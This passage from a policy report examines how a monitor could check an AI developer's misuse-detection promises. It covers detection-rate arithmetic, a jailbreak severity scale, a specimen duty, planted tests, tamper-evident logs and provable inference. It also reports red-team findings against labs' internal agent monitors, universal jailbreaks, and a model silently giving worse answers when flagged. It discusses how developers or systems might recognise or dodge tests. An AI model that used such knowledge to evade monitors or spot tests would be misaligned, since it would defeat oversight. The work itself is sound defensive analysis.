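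Amodei's original commitment might be a better basis. He wanted evaluators to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and Anthropic's commitments include its June 30 promises on misuse, so METR could check those promises without changing the purpose of its access. But METR would have to want the job, and detecting misuse by customers is not closely related to its main interest.

METR already has one of the necessary skills. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same with OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found new weaknesses. Each company presumably thought its system was reasonably good, but one or two outsiders found ways past it in only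 three weeks. Outsiders could use the same method to test a system that looks for malicious customers.

Misuse would in some ways be an easier subject for evaluators than loss of control, which METR has chosen. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Writing about loss of control, she argued that companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The June promises on misuse are vague too, but an evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could determine whether the company told officials about a jailbreak it found on a given day.

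An evaluator who took on this work would have to read customers' conversations to monitor for misuse, and so would become a target for attackers. METR has had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later searched METR's public systems for weak points. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Customers' conversations could include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which a thief would want much more than access to public models.

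## Writing a misuse-detection duty that can be checked

No monitor could certify that Anthropic has kept its June promise to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", because the wording doesn't define what would break it. Suppose one developer has two analysts who read a few hundred conversations a week, while another scans every conversation and closes 500 accounts a month. Both look for trouble without waiting for a complaint, and both act on what they find. Only a developer that did nothing would clearly be in breach. "Security risks" is also vague. It could mean a customer writing ransomware, a new jailbreak or a thief copying the model's weights.

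A finding of breach could nevertheless help take a model off the market. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the last paragraph of the June 30 letter, in which the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider the license requirement if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter contains no criteria for deciding that, and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal, so the outcome could depend partly on a monitor's opinion about the word "proactively". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' own policies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, so they can't always supply the missing standard.

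### Outcome, process and performance

An outcome duty, which requires the developer to allow no serious misuse, is the simplest to write and covers what the public cares about, but no developer could keep it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. An outcome duty also gives the developer a reason not to look for misuse. The monitor can count only the misuse that somebody has found, so a developer that searches less will have a cleaner record. A serious outcome, such as an attack on a hospital that investigators trace to the model, is more useful as a reason to open an inquiry into what the developer knew.

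A process duty requires the developer to run particular controls. In a May 2025 report on its protections, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, payments to researchers who find flaws, threat intelligence and rapid response. A monitor can check fairly easily that each of these exists. An outsider can also write the list. The nonprofit FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards from defences that developers already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the tests of four leading models that FAR.AI published with the standard. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

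A process duty is weak because a control can run constantly and still catch very little. A fixed list of controls also goes out of date as attackers adapt, and even good controls fail against some attacks. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this was not a rival's attempt to discredit the test.

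A performance duty requires the developer to catch a set share of a specified type of misuse. It leaves the developer free to choose its methods and gives the monitor a number to check. Outsiders already publish roughly similar numbers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

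These figures also show how easily a performance duty can measure the wrong thing. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. But a developer that noticed the first few attempts and closed the account would stop most such attackers, and the success rate for a single attempt would not reflect this. A misuse-detection duty should therefore count whole campaigns by one customer and set a time limit for catching them.

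A performance duty has two other weaknesses. The developer will concentrate on the types of misuse the duty names and may neglect the rest. Since nobody knows how much real misuse there is, the monitor must also estimate the detection rate from simulated cases, which may be easier to catch than real ones. Even so, performance seems the best basis for the duty. A short list of required processes, such as keeping logs, would make performance measurable.

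### Why most flags are false

Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are malicious, and the developer's system has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The system flags 95 of the malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags are malicious.

| False-positive rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Analysts needed each day |
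|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% | 210 |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% | 23 |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 100 | 49% | 4 |

The last column assumes that an analyst spends ten minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day. At the highest false-positive rate, each analyst would read 48 conversations a day and find a real case about once every two days. Analysts would probably start clearing flags without reading them properly, and the detection rate would fall even if the software stayed the same.

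Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 100 malicious conversations would add only five real flags. It would help more for the developer to add a slower, more careful automated check between the classifier and the analysts. If that check kept 95% of the real flags and removed 99% of the false ones, analysts would see about 90 real cases and 100 false ones a day. The overall detection rate would drop from 95% to about 90%. A duty that requires "95% detection" therefore has to state whether the classifier must flag 95% of malicious conversations or whether 95% must reach an analyst.

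If the system blocks whatever it flags, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means over 3.6 million wrongly blocked conversations a year. These errors won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose 1% of conversations concern computer security and all the false flags fall on those. Then the system blocks one in ten of the harmless conversations about security, though its overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%. Many of the people it blocks will be trying to protect software from attackers.

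A duty to report every flag would result in about 3.7 million reports to the government a year, over 99% of them about people who had done nothing wrong. Banks create a similar problem when they file reports defensively, but reports of flagged AI use would also contain private conversations. The duty to report should therefore begin only after an analyst has confirmed misuse.

The duty therefore needs a limit on false positives as well as a minimum detection rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) compares models this way, using an index that combines how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones.

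### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

A developer also has to know which jailbreaks to report. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

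- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique unlocks;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company's examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

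A jailbreak's rating can change over time because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would rate CJS-0.

This is sensible, because a government gains little by suppressing help that attackers can get elsewhere. But it also favours Anthropic in the dispute that led to the scale. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the jailbreak that prompted the government to restrict two models would probably rate CJS-0, and the company would not have had to report it under a duty that began at CJS-3. Amazon is one of the partners working on the scale, which makes it less likely that the scale was deliberately designed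 to excuse Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks themselves. A developer that advertises its model's resistance to attack has an incentive to understate the severity of a successful jailbreak. The rule against lowering the final level gives only limited protection, because the developer also chooses the four scores that determine it. The incentive to understate would be stronger if a high rating could bring back a restriction. The Miami Herald, citing Politico, reported in June that Anthropic and the government were drafting a joint framework to decide when the government could intervene.

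Resilient Cyber raises a different objection, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's scale. For years, federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Similarly, the same jailbreak is much less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's servers. A reporting rule should therefore consider actual use as well as the rating.

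Someone other than the developers could own the scale. Resilient Cyber prefers OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, though Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. That would deal with the developers' conflict of interest, but the government has interests too and may be in dispute with companies whose models it rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system in November, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A common scale would make developers' ratings comparable, but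 the developers would still be setting the scale for their own models.

The parties to an agreement don't have to settle this argument first. They could adopt one dated version of Anthropic's scale and have the developer and the monitor score each jailbreak separately. If the scores differed, the developer would report the jailbreak at the higher level and could dispute the rating afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest something similar for outside researchers, who could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often they did so.

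### A specimen duty

These seven clauses turn the June promise into something a monitor could check. The numbers are illustrative, and a real agreement should set them after a trial period.

> **Clause 1. Covered misuse.** Covered misuse is any attempt by a customer to get the model's help with an activity in Annex A. It also includes any attempt to get help with an activity in Annex B, unless the developer has verified that the customer has authority to carry out that activity.

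Anthropic has published lists that could serve as a first draft of both annexes. Annex A would contain its "prohibited" uses, which include writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, and stealing data. Annex B would contain its "high-risk dual use" activities, which include writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Security professionals do both legitimately, and only the customer's identity and authority distinguish that work from a crime. Anthropic blocks these activities on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to trusted users.

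One item on the second list would be hard to enforce. Anthropic wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so the set of blocked searches changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Annex B could name the models to use for comparison and be updated every quarter. The lists also cover only cyber misuse and leave out fraud that involves no malware. An authority worried about biological weapons would need to add misuse related to them.

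> **Clause 2 (channels).** The duty covers every channel through which customers use the model, including resellers. The developer may not sell through a reseller that refuses to give the monitor equivalent records.

Anthropic offers Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Without this clause, a developer could watch its own customers closely while attackers bought access through the cloud services, much as criminals used the payments that TD Bank didn't monitor. The cloud companies may not want to show Anthropic their customer lists, since some of them compete with it, but they could give the records directly to the monitor. Microsoft might be willing to help, because its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider "Know Your Customer" checks that are stricter where the risk is higher.

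> **Clause 3, minimum performance.** The developer must send at least 90% of the monitor's test cases in each class of covered misuse to an analyst within 24 hours. It may send no more than one in 10,000 harmless conversations to an analyst. It must keep wrongful blocks below a limit for each type of work.

The developer has to reach 90% in each class separately, so it can't make up for missing attacks on power grids by catching thousands of phishing emails. The detection rate can be measured with planted test cases. The limit on harmless conversations matches the middle row of the table, roughly 1,000 a day for a model of that size.

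Blocking needs its own limit because Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk security requests on Fable 5, and sending all of those to analysts would make the dangerous ones harder to find. A separate limit for each type of work would also show when a system looks accurate overall but blocks a tenth of security researchers' requests.

> **Clause 4 (log retention)** The developer must keep every conversation for 30 days, or for 90 days if an analyst has cleared it. Until the duty ends, it must keep confirmed cases and a record of every decision (without the conversation's text).

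Anthropic already keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days. Keeping cleared conversations longer lets a monitor who visits every quarter check whether analysts dismissed real misuse. After the developer deletes these conversations, the decision records would still show how many cases each analyst closed and how fast.

> **Clause 5 (Reporting)** The developer must report a jailbreak within 24 hours of receiving credible evidence that it may rate CJS-3 or higher. It must report any confirmed case in which the model gave substantial help with covered misuse within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives or essential services are at risk. It must report everything else as monthly totals.

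Jailbreaks and misuse need separate rules. A researcher may discover a critical jailbreak that nobody has used, and a criminal may get useful help without a jailbreak by asking innocent-looking questions. Reports of jailbreaks and of misuse would all go to both the authority and the monitor.

The deadline starts when the developer receives the evidence, whereas Anthropic promises to act immediately on the worst jailbreaks only once it has confirmed their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that a developer might delay because a record of a known danger could help someone sue it for negligence, so it may be better off leaving a report unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

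Policy drafts already commonly include deadlines that depend on severity. A template safety framework from METR (2025) sets them for serious incidents. METR based a later version mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and cautioned that the template wasn't what it would recommend if regulation didn't require it.

> **Clause 6, change control.** The developer must tell the monitor 14 days before any change that could reduce detection or shorten retention, and within 24 hours after an emergency change. Only a written agreement between the developer and the authority can change the annexes or the version of the severity scale.

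Anthropic warns that it may change its classifiers, and so the uses they block, in response to experience. It also revises its broader safety policy often. Three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of each, which is good practice, but a monitor still can't measure a company against a standard that the company can rewrite alone. The exception for emergencies is needed because a developer should fix a serious jailbreak the day it learns of it. After any large change, the monitor would repeat the performance tests.

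> **Clause 7 (End date)** The duty ends after 12 months unless the authority renews it in writing and gives reasons. The developer may ask to end it sooner if models that anyone can download give comparable help with the listed activities.

The early exit rests on the same reasoning as Log4Shell's changing score. Once an attacker can run an equally capable model on a private machine, monitoring Fable 5's customers protects fewer people but still intrudes on the customers' privacy. The developer would have to prove that the other model is comparable, and the monitor could test the claim. Any later model would need its own duty, since a bigger jump in ability might require different annexes and limits.

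### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

At 10 million conversations a day, a 30-day rule means the developer always holds about 300 million conversations, about 3,000 of them malicious. The rest may include medical questions, legal problems and companies' unreleased code. Thieves could steal them, and a court or government agency could demand them for reasons unrelated to misuse. Under clause 4, the developer would also hold about 60,000 harmless conversations more than 30 days old, only because the system flagged them by mistake and an analyst cleared them.

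A shorter period would reduce these risks but make patient attackers harder to catch. With seven days' retention, the developer would hold 70 million conversations, but an analyst who became suspicious of a customer could see only the last week of a month-long job. It's hard to choose a retention period without evidence about how long real attacks take. Developers probably have some of that evidence in their records of closed accounts, and a trial period would let the monitor examine it.

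Human review is a separate intrusion, because even under the limit in clause 3, analysts would read about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. The monitor should read far fewer and should avoid choosing them at random. In the example, one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, so a monitor who read 10,000 random conversations a month would expect to find one malicious conversation every ten months. The monitor would learn much more, and expose fewer people, by planting test cases and reviewing a sample of the analysts' decisions.

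The agreement could reduce the harm further by having the monitor read conversations on the developer's premises, with customers' names hidden until someone has confirmed misuse. It could also require a log of every search the monitor makes, and forbid the authority from using the monitor to look up a particular person. These rules would slow some investigations, but without them a government could use the monitor to find out what a journalist or political opponent had asked a chatbot.

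Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may be unable to accept any retention. The developer could offer them a shorter retention period in exchange for stricter checks on their identity and on who uses their accounts. That would protect their patients and clients, but it would also make a stolen hospital login more valuable to an attacker, because the developer would delete records of the attacker's activity sooner.

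## Testing whether misuse detection works

A developer can count the malicious conversations its analysts confirm, but nobody has a list of the ones its detection system missed. In the running example of 10 million conversations a day, the system flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones. To verify that 95% rate, a monitor has to find some of the missed conversations or create test cases whose correct classification is already known.

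Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations hardly helps. There are about 9.99 million of them a day, so a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.005 malicious ones on average. Finding nothing would also prove very little, because the monitor would find nothing about 90% of the time even if the system had caught none of the 100 malicious conversations. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five that the system missed, the monitor would have to read about 4.5 million conversations, nearly half the day's traffic. This figure comes from the formula that nuclear inspectors use for sampling cans of plutonium.

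### Planted test cases

A monitor can avoid this problem by simulating misuse. It would open accounts as a customer would, through the developer's products and resellers, and ask for help with activities the duty covers. The targets could be computers the monitor owns, so a successful attack harms nobody. The monitor would keep a private list of what it sent and when. After 24 hours, the limit in the specimen duty, it would compare the list with the developer's records of what reached an analyst.

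It needs those records because the account may not show whether the system caught anything. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an example from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. If a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models, Fable 5 would give worse answers without telling the user. A tester who got a poor answer could not have told whether the classifier had flagged the request or the model had just done badly.

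If the system misses a share *p* of cases, the chance that it catches *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So if the system catches all 300 planted cases, the monitor can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of cases like them. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, tells them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects. Similarly, a monitor needs to ask whether the developer's staff could have added flags to the records after learning about the test, since a perfect score would then mean little.

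The specimen duty requires the developer to catch 90% of cases in each class of misuse. Catching all of 30 planted cases would be enough to support that figure, but the test would be unfair, because a system that catches 95% of cases would pass only about one time in five. A test with 300 cases that allows up to 21 misses works better, because the 95% system would pass about 95% of the time, and a system that catches exactly 90% would pass only about 5% of the time. Testing ten classes of misuse this way would require 3,000 planted cases, or about 33 a day over a quarter.

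This arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent. If the monitor writes ten attacks and rewords each one 30 times, the system may catch or miss all 30 versions together. The evidence is then closer to ten cases than to 300, and ten cases without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

A more basic limit is that the monitor can plant only the kinds of misuse it knows about. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has met this problem with money laundering. It set out to build a realistic set of artificial transactions with hidden laundering patterns, so that firms could test new detection tools, and its report lists changes in criminal behaviour among the risks ahead (FCA, 2026). A monitor could reduce the problem by adding cases modelled on recent real attacks and hiring new testers from time to time, but a score of 99% would still apply only to the kinds of attack the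 monitor had planted.

The developer may also recognise the tests. A new account with no history of ordinary use, paid for with a card from the monitor's bank, would be easy to spot. The monitor could first use its accounts for harmless work for several weeks, and the agreement could forbid the developer from looking for them. A few of the developer's lawyers would have to know that tests were under way, but nobody who works on detection should know which accounts were involved. The monitor could also compare how the developer's staff treat planted and real cases. If staff close planted accounts within an hour but take three days to close real ones, they have probably recognised the tests.

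Because planted cases are kept secret, an analyst may confirm one as misuse, and the developer would then have to report it to the government within 72 hours. After the 24-hour limit has passed, the monitor should tell the developer that the case was planted, so that officials don't investigate a fictitious customer.

### How Britain tests sanctions screening

The FCA already runs simpler planted tests. Banks and other financial firms must check their customers against the UK's list of people and organisations under sanctions. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms that screened their customers had found no true match since 2022. That record alone doesn't show whether a firm had no sanctioned customers or its software didn't work.

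To test the software, the FCA has firms load an artificial data set into their screening systems, according to the trade body UK Finance. In a speech republished by Comsure, the FCA said it had asked firms to run the test themselves and then visited those that missed names it expected them to find.

When the test names matched the sanctions list exactly, 90% of the alerts that firms' systems raised identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75% when the spelling differed slightly. These are shares of the alerts raised, so they aren't quite detection rates. Some systems missed names because they skipped one-word names by default, and others because the names were longer than their character limit. In several cases, the firm had to ask its software supplier why a name had produced no alert.

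These firms knew they were being tested and still did badly on misspelled names, which suggests that even an announced test of an AI developer would be worth running. But spelling variants are much easier to generate than disguised requests for help with a cyberattack. A firm that runs the test itself can also correct its settings first, so the AI developer's monitor should send its test cases through the live service without warning.

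### Looking where missed cases collect

Most classifiers score each conversation, and the system flags those above a threshold. A monitor can learn more from reading conversations that scored just below the threshold than from reading random ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 conversations a day score just below it and that two of the five missed cases are among them. One in 1,000 of these would be malicious, compared with one in 2 million of all unflagged conversations. An analyst could read 1,000 of them in about 21 working days and would expect to find one malicious conversation.

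Banks use below-the-line testing to check whether an alert threshold is missing real cases. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* describes raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring the results. If a developer slightly lowers the threshold on its misuse classifier and finds many real cases, the threshold was probably too high. If it finds none, either the threshold is sensible or the classifier scores disguised attacks far below it. Only testing with planted cases can show which explanation is right.

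Software also dismisses some flags that were correct. In the running example, the second automated check discards about 9,900 flagged conversations a day before analysts see them, and roughly five of those are malicious. The classifier misses about the same number in the other 9.99 million conversations, so a monitor with limited time should start with the discarded flags.

*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a bank whose software scores each alert and dismisses the low-risk ones. Staff check a sample of the dismissed alerts, and the bank tracks how often the software was wrong.

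The Hong Kong regulator also rebuilt banks' detection rules from their written specifications, ran them, and compared the alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended. A monitor at an AI developer could do the same by running the documented classifier over a day's stored conversations and comparing its flags with the recorded ones. A difference might mean that the developer had changed the threshold or that some traffic never reached the classifier. The FCA found a similar gap in coverage at a bank where a faulty data feed had left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period, which routine monitoring had failed to detect.

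### Incidents that outsiders find

Victims of cyberattacks, security firms and other AI companies sometimes discover misuse without the developer's help. The monitor can check how many of these cases the developer had already flagged. If outsiders trace 20 incidents to the model and the developer had flagged 12, the detection rate for those incidents is 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

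Two separate lists also allow a rough estimate of total misuse. Suppose the developer found 40 cases in the same period, including those 12. If the two lists are independent, the developer found about 60% of all cases, so the total is about 40 ÷ 0.6, or 67. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. But the developer and the outsiders will both tend to find clumsy attackers, and a skilled one may appear on neither list. The real total is then higher than 67 and the detection rate lower than 60%.

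Such incidents often come to light months later, after the developer has deleted the conversations. The specimen duty requires the developer to keep a record of every decision, so the monitor could still check whether anyone had flagged the account.

### Logs that show tampering

Nearly every check so far depends on the developer's records, and ZTE and Binance both showed that a company under pressure may hide things. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Software computes a short fingerprint of each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering or deleting an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The developer would send the monitor the latest fingerprint every hour. If the developer then changed an earlier entry, the log's fingerprints would no longer match the ones the monitor already had.

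The fingerprint is a few dozen characters long and doesn't reveal what a customer wrote, so the monitor can hold it without holding the conversation. The developer can also delete the conversation after 30 days and leave the fingerprint in the chain.

This protects entries only after the developer has written them. An analyst can enter a false reason for clearing a flag, and the log will preserve it. The log also doesn't show whether the developer recorded every conversation. The monitor can check for missing entries with planted cases, because it knows when it sent each one and can look for the entry. It should count a case with no entry as a miss. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for audits in general, under which an auditor draws a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

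### What staff do with real flags

Detection software achieves little if staff mishandle its alerts. In reports of suspected sanctions breaches, the FCA found that mishandled alerts were a common cause. At one bank, analysts trying to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory step and missed links to a sanctioned shipowner. At another, staff marked a customer's account as frozen but didn't know how to restrict it, so a debit card payment still went through. An AI developer could make the same mistake by closing a customer's chat account but leaving their API access open.

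A monitor can rejudge a sample of the flags that analysts cleared, without seeing the original decision. The 3/*n* rule is less reassuring here than with planted cases. If the monitor rereads 300 cleared flags and finds no real misuse, fewer than about 1% of cleared flags are real misuse. But under the specimen duty, analysts may clear about 1,000 flags a day, so they could still be dismissing up to ten of roughly 100 real cases a day. To lower that limit to one, the monitor would need to reread about 3,000 cleared flags and find no misuse again.

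Timing is easier to check, because the log records when each flag arrived and when someone acted on it. In 2025, British financial firms took an average of 116 days to report a suspected sanctions breach after identifying it. A developer that took that long to report a serious jailbreak would miss the specimen duty's deadline by nearly four months, however good its classifier was.

### What government testers gained from deeper access

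Before the 2026 dispute, Anthropic had given government testers much more access than an ordinary account provides. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers received early versions of the classifiers, documents on how the protections worked and their known weaknesses, and versions of the model with different amounts of protection, including none. They could also see the classifiers' scores during testing.

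Anthropic says the documents let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly". The testers could tell from the scores whether a change had brought them closer to getting past the protections, which a plain refusal would not have shown. Because they came back repeatedly, they learned more about the system and found more complex weaknesses. One finding led Anthropic to redesign part of its protections instead of just blocking that attack. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic doesn't compare these testers with a similar team that lacked the access. But testers who can see the scores probably find at least as many weaknesses as those who can't.

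A monitor would want to see the detection system's scores, but shouldn't use tests run with that access to measure the detection rate. Most attackers can't see the scores, so testers who can will evade detection more often than a typical criminal. Their results show how the system might fail against a very well-informed opponent. The monitor could have one team attack the system with full access and another plant test cases without any access, and report the results separately.

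### Checking conversations without reading them

Some newer methods, such as secure enclaves, could reduce how much private material a monitor has to see. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs a program on data without letting even the computer's owner look inside. The monitor could put its own misuse detector in one, and the developer could feed in a day's conversations. Only an agreed result would come out, such as the number of conversations that the monitor's detector flagged and the developer's didn't. The monitor would not read the conversations, and the developer would not learn what the monitor was looking for. The chip can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program ran.

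The hardware exists, but there is little experience of using it this way. OpenMined, which makes software for privacy-preserving research, has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. As of January 2026, the tests had covered only small systems that weren't serving customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* also notes that Nvidia's promised protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The developer or its cloud company has the chips in its own building, so a monitor who suspected deliberate cheating would have to consider such attacks.

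Cryptography can provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. Each answer then comes with a proof that a model with those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. This would help evaluators, who can't currently confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

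Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters whose weights Meta has published. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

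This is a large improvement, but proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it. If each of the 10 million daily conversations were 1,024 tokens long, the developer would need about 1,080 H100s running nonstop to prove them all. The proofs, at nearly 19 megabytes each, would fill about 188 terabytes a day. Proving a random sample of one in a thousand conversations would take about one H100. That might be enough for a monitor, as long as the developer had to commit to its answers before learning which ones the monitor would pick.

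*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation and also relies on sampling. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals only randomly chosen parts for checking. This gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, but a provider that cheated often would probably get caught.

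FlashProve isn't ready for a monitor to rely on. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress" and won't promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code all match. Even a finished version would identify only the model, so a developer could switch off its misuse classifier and still prove that Fable 5 had written every answer. The classifier is also an AI model, so the developer could in principle commit to its weights too and prove what score it gave a conversation. The monitor would then know that the classifier had run, but would still need planted cases to learn whether the score was right.

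### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it. The levels apply to audits of a whole company, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
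| 2, moderate | Months | Direct evidence from a sample of systems, records and interviews | Long-running concealment; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

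In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest level was achievable immediately, and they expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if companies and others soon invested heavily.

An auditor at the second level assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. That assumption would be risky for a release condition, because a bad report could bring back the restriction and cost the developer most of its sales of the model. ZTE lied to the government when it had a similar amount to lose. But the fourth level, which is meant to catch this kind of deception, may not exist for at least another year.

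A monitor with one narrow duty to check doesn't have to wait for tamper-evident logs to be built into all of a company's systems. Such a log for one team's decisions is much simpler to keep, and planted cases of misuse work even if the developer is dishonest, provided it can't recognise them. With both, a monitor could be fairly sure of the detection rate on every channel it had tested. It would have much weaker grounds for saying that no other channels existed, so its report should give a separate level of assurance for each claim.

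## Legal authority and penalties

If a monitor reported that Anthropic had broken its June promises, the Commerce Department's main response would be another is-informed letter. It could not revoke a license, because Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30. The department sent the first letter without needing a broken promise and could send a second even if Anthropic kept every commitment, so the promises give it a better reason to act without adding to its legal power.

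### What the law still requires of Anthropic

A few general laws would cover some breaches. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so Anthropic could face prosecution if it told officials it had reported every serious jailbreak when it hadn't. That law wouldn't cover a company that openly stopped looking for misuse, because it would have made no false statement. The FTC might argue that Anthropic deceived its customers by publishing promises it didn't keep, much as it accused Facebook of misleading users. It would have to show that the promises mattered to customers, and it would have to rely on the narrower promises that Anthropic published, because customers never saw the ones in Lutnick's letter until the press reported them.

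The government could also claim that the June exchange was a contract, since Anthropic made promises and the department lifted the restriction. Courts are reluctant to treat a regulator's decision as a contract. Even if a court did, the usual remedy is money for losses, and the government would struggle to show that a late jailbreak report had cost it money.

The remaining option is a second letter, which would have the same legal weakness as the first. No court has decided whether using a model on an American server is an export, and Anthropic might contest the letter this time.

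### Four legal bases for a monitor

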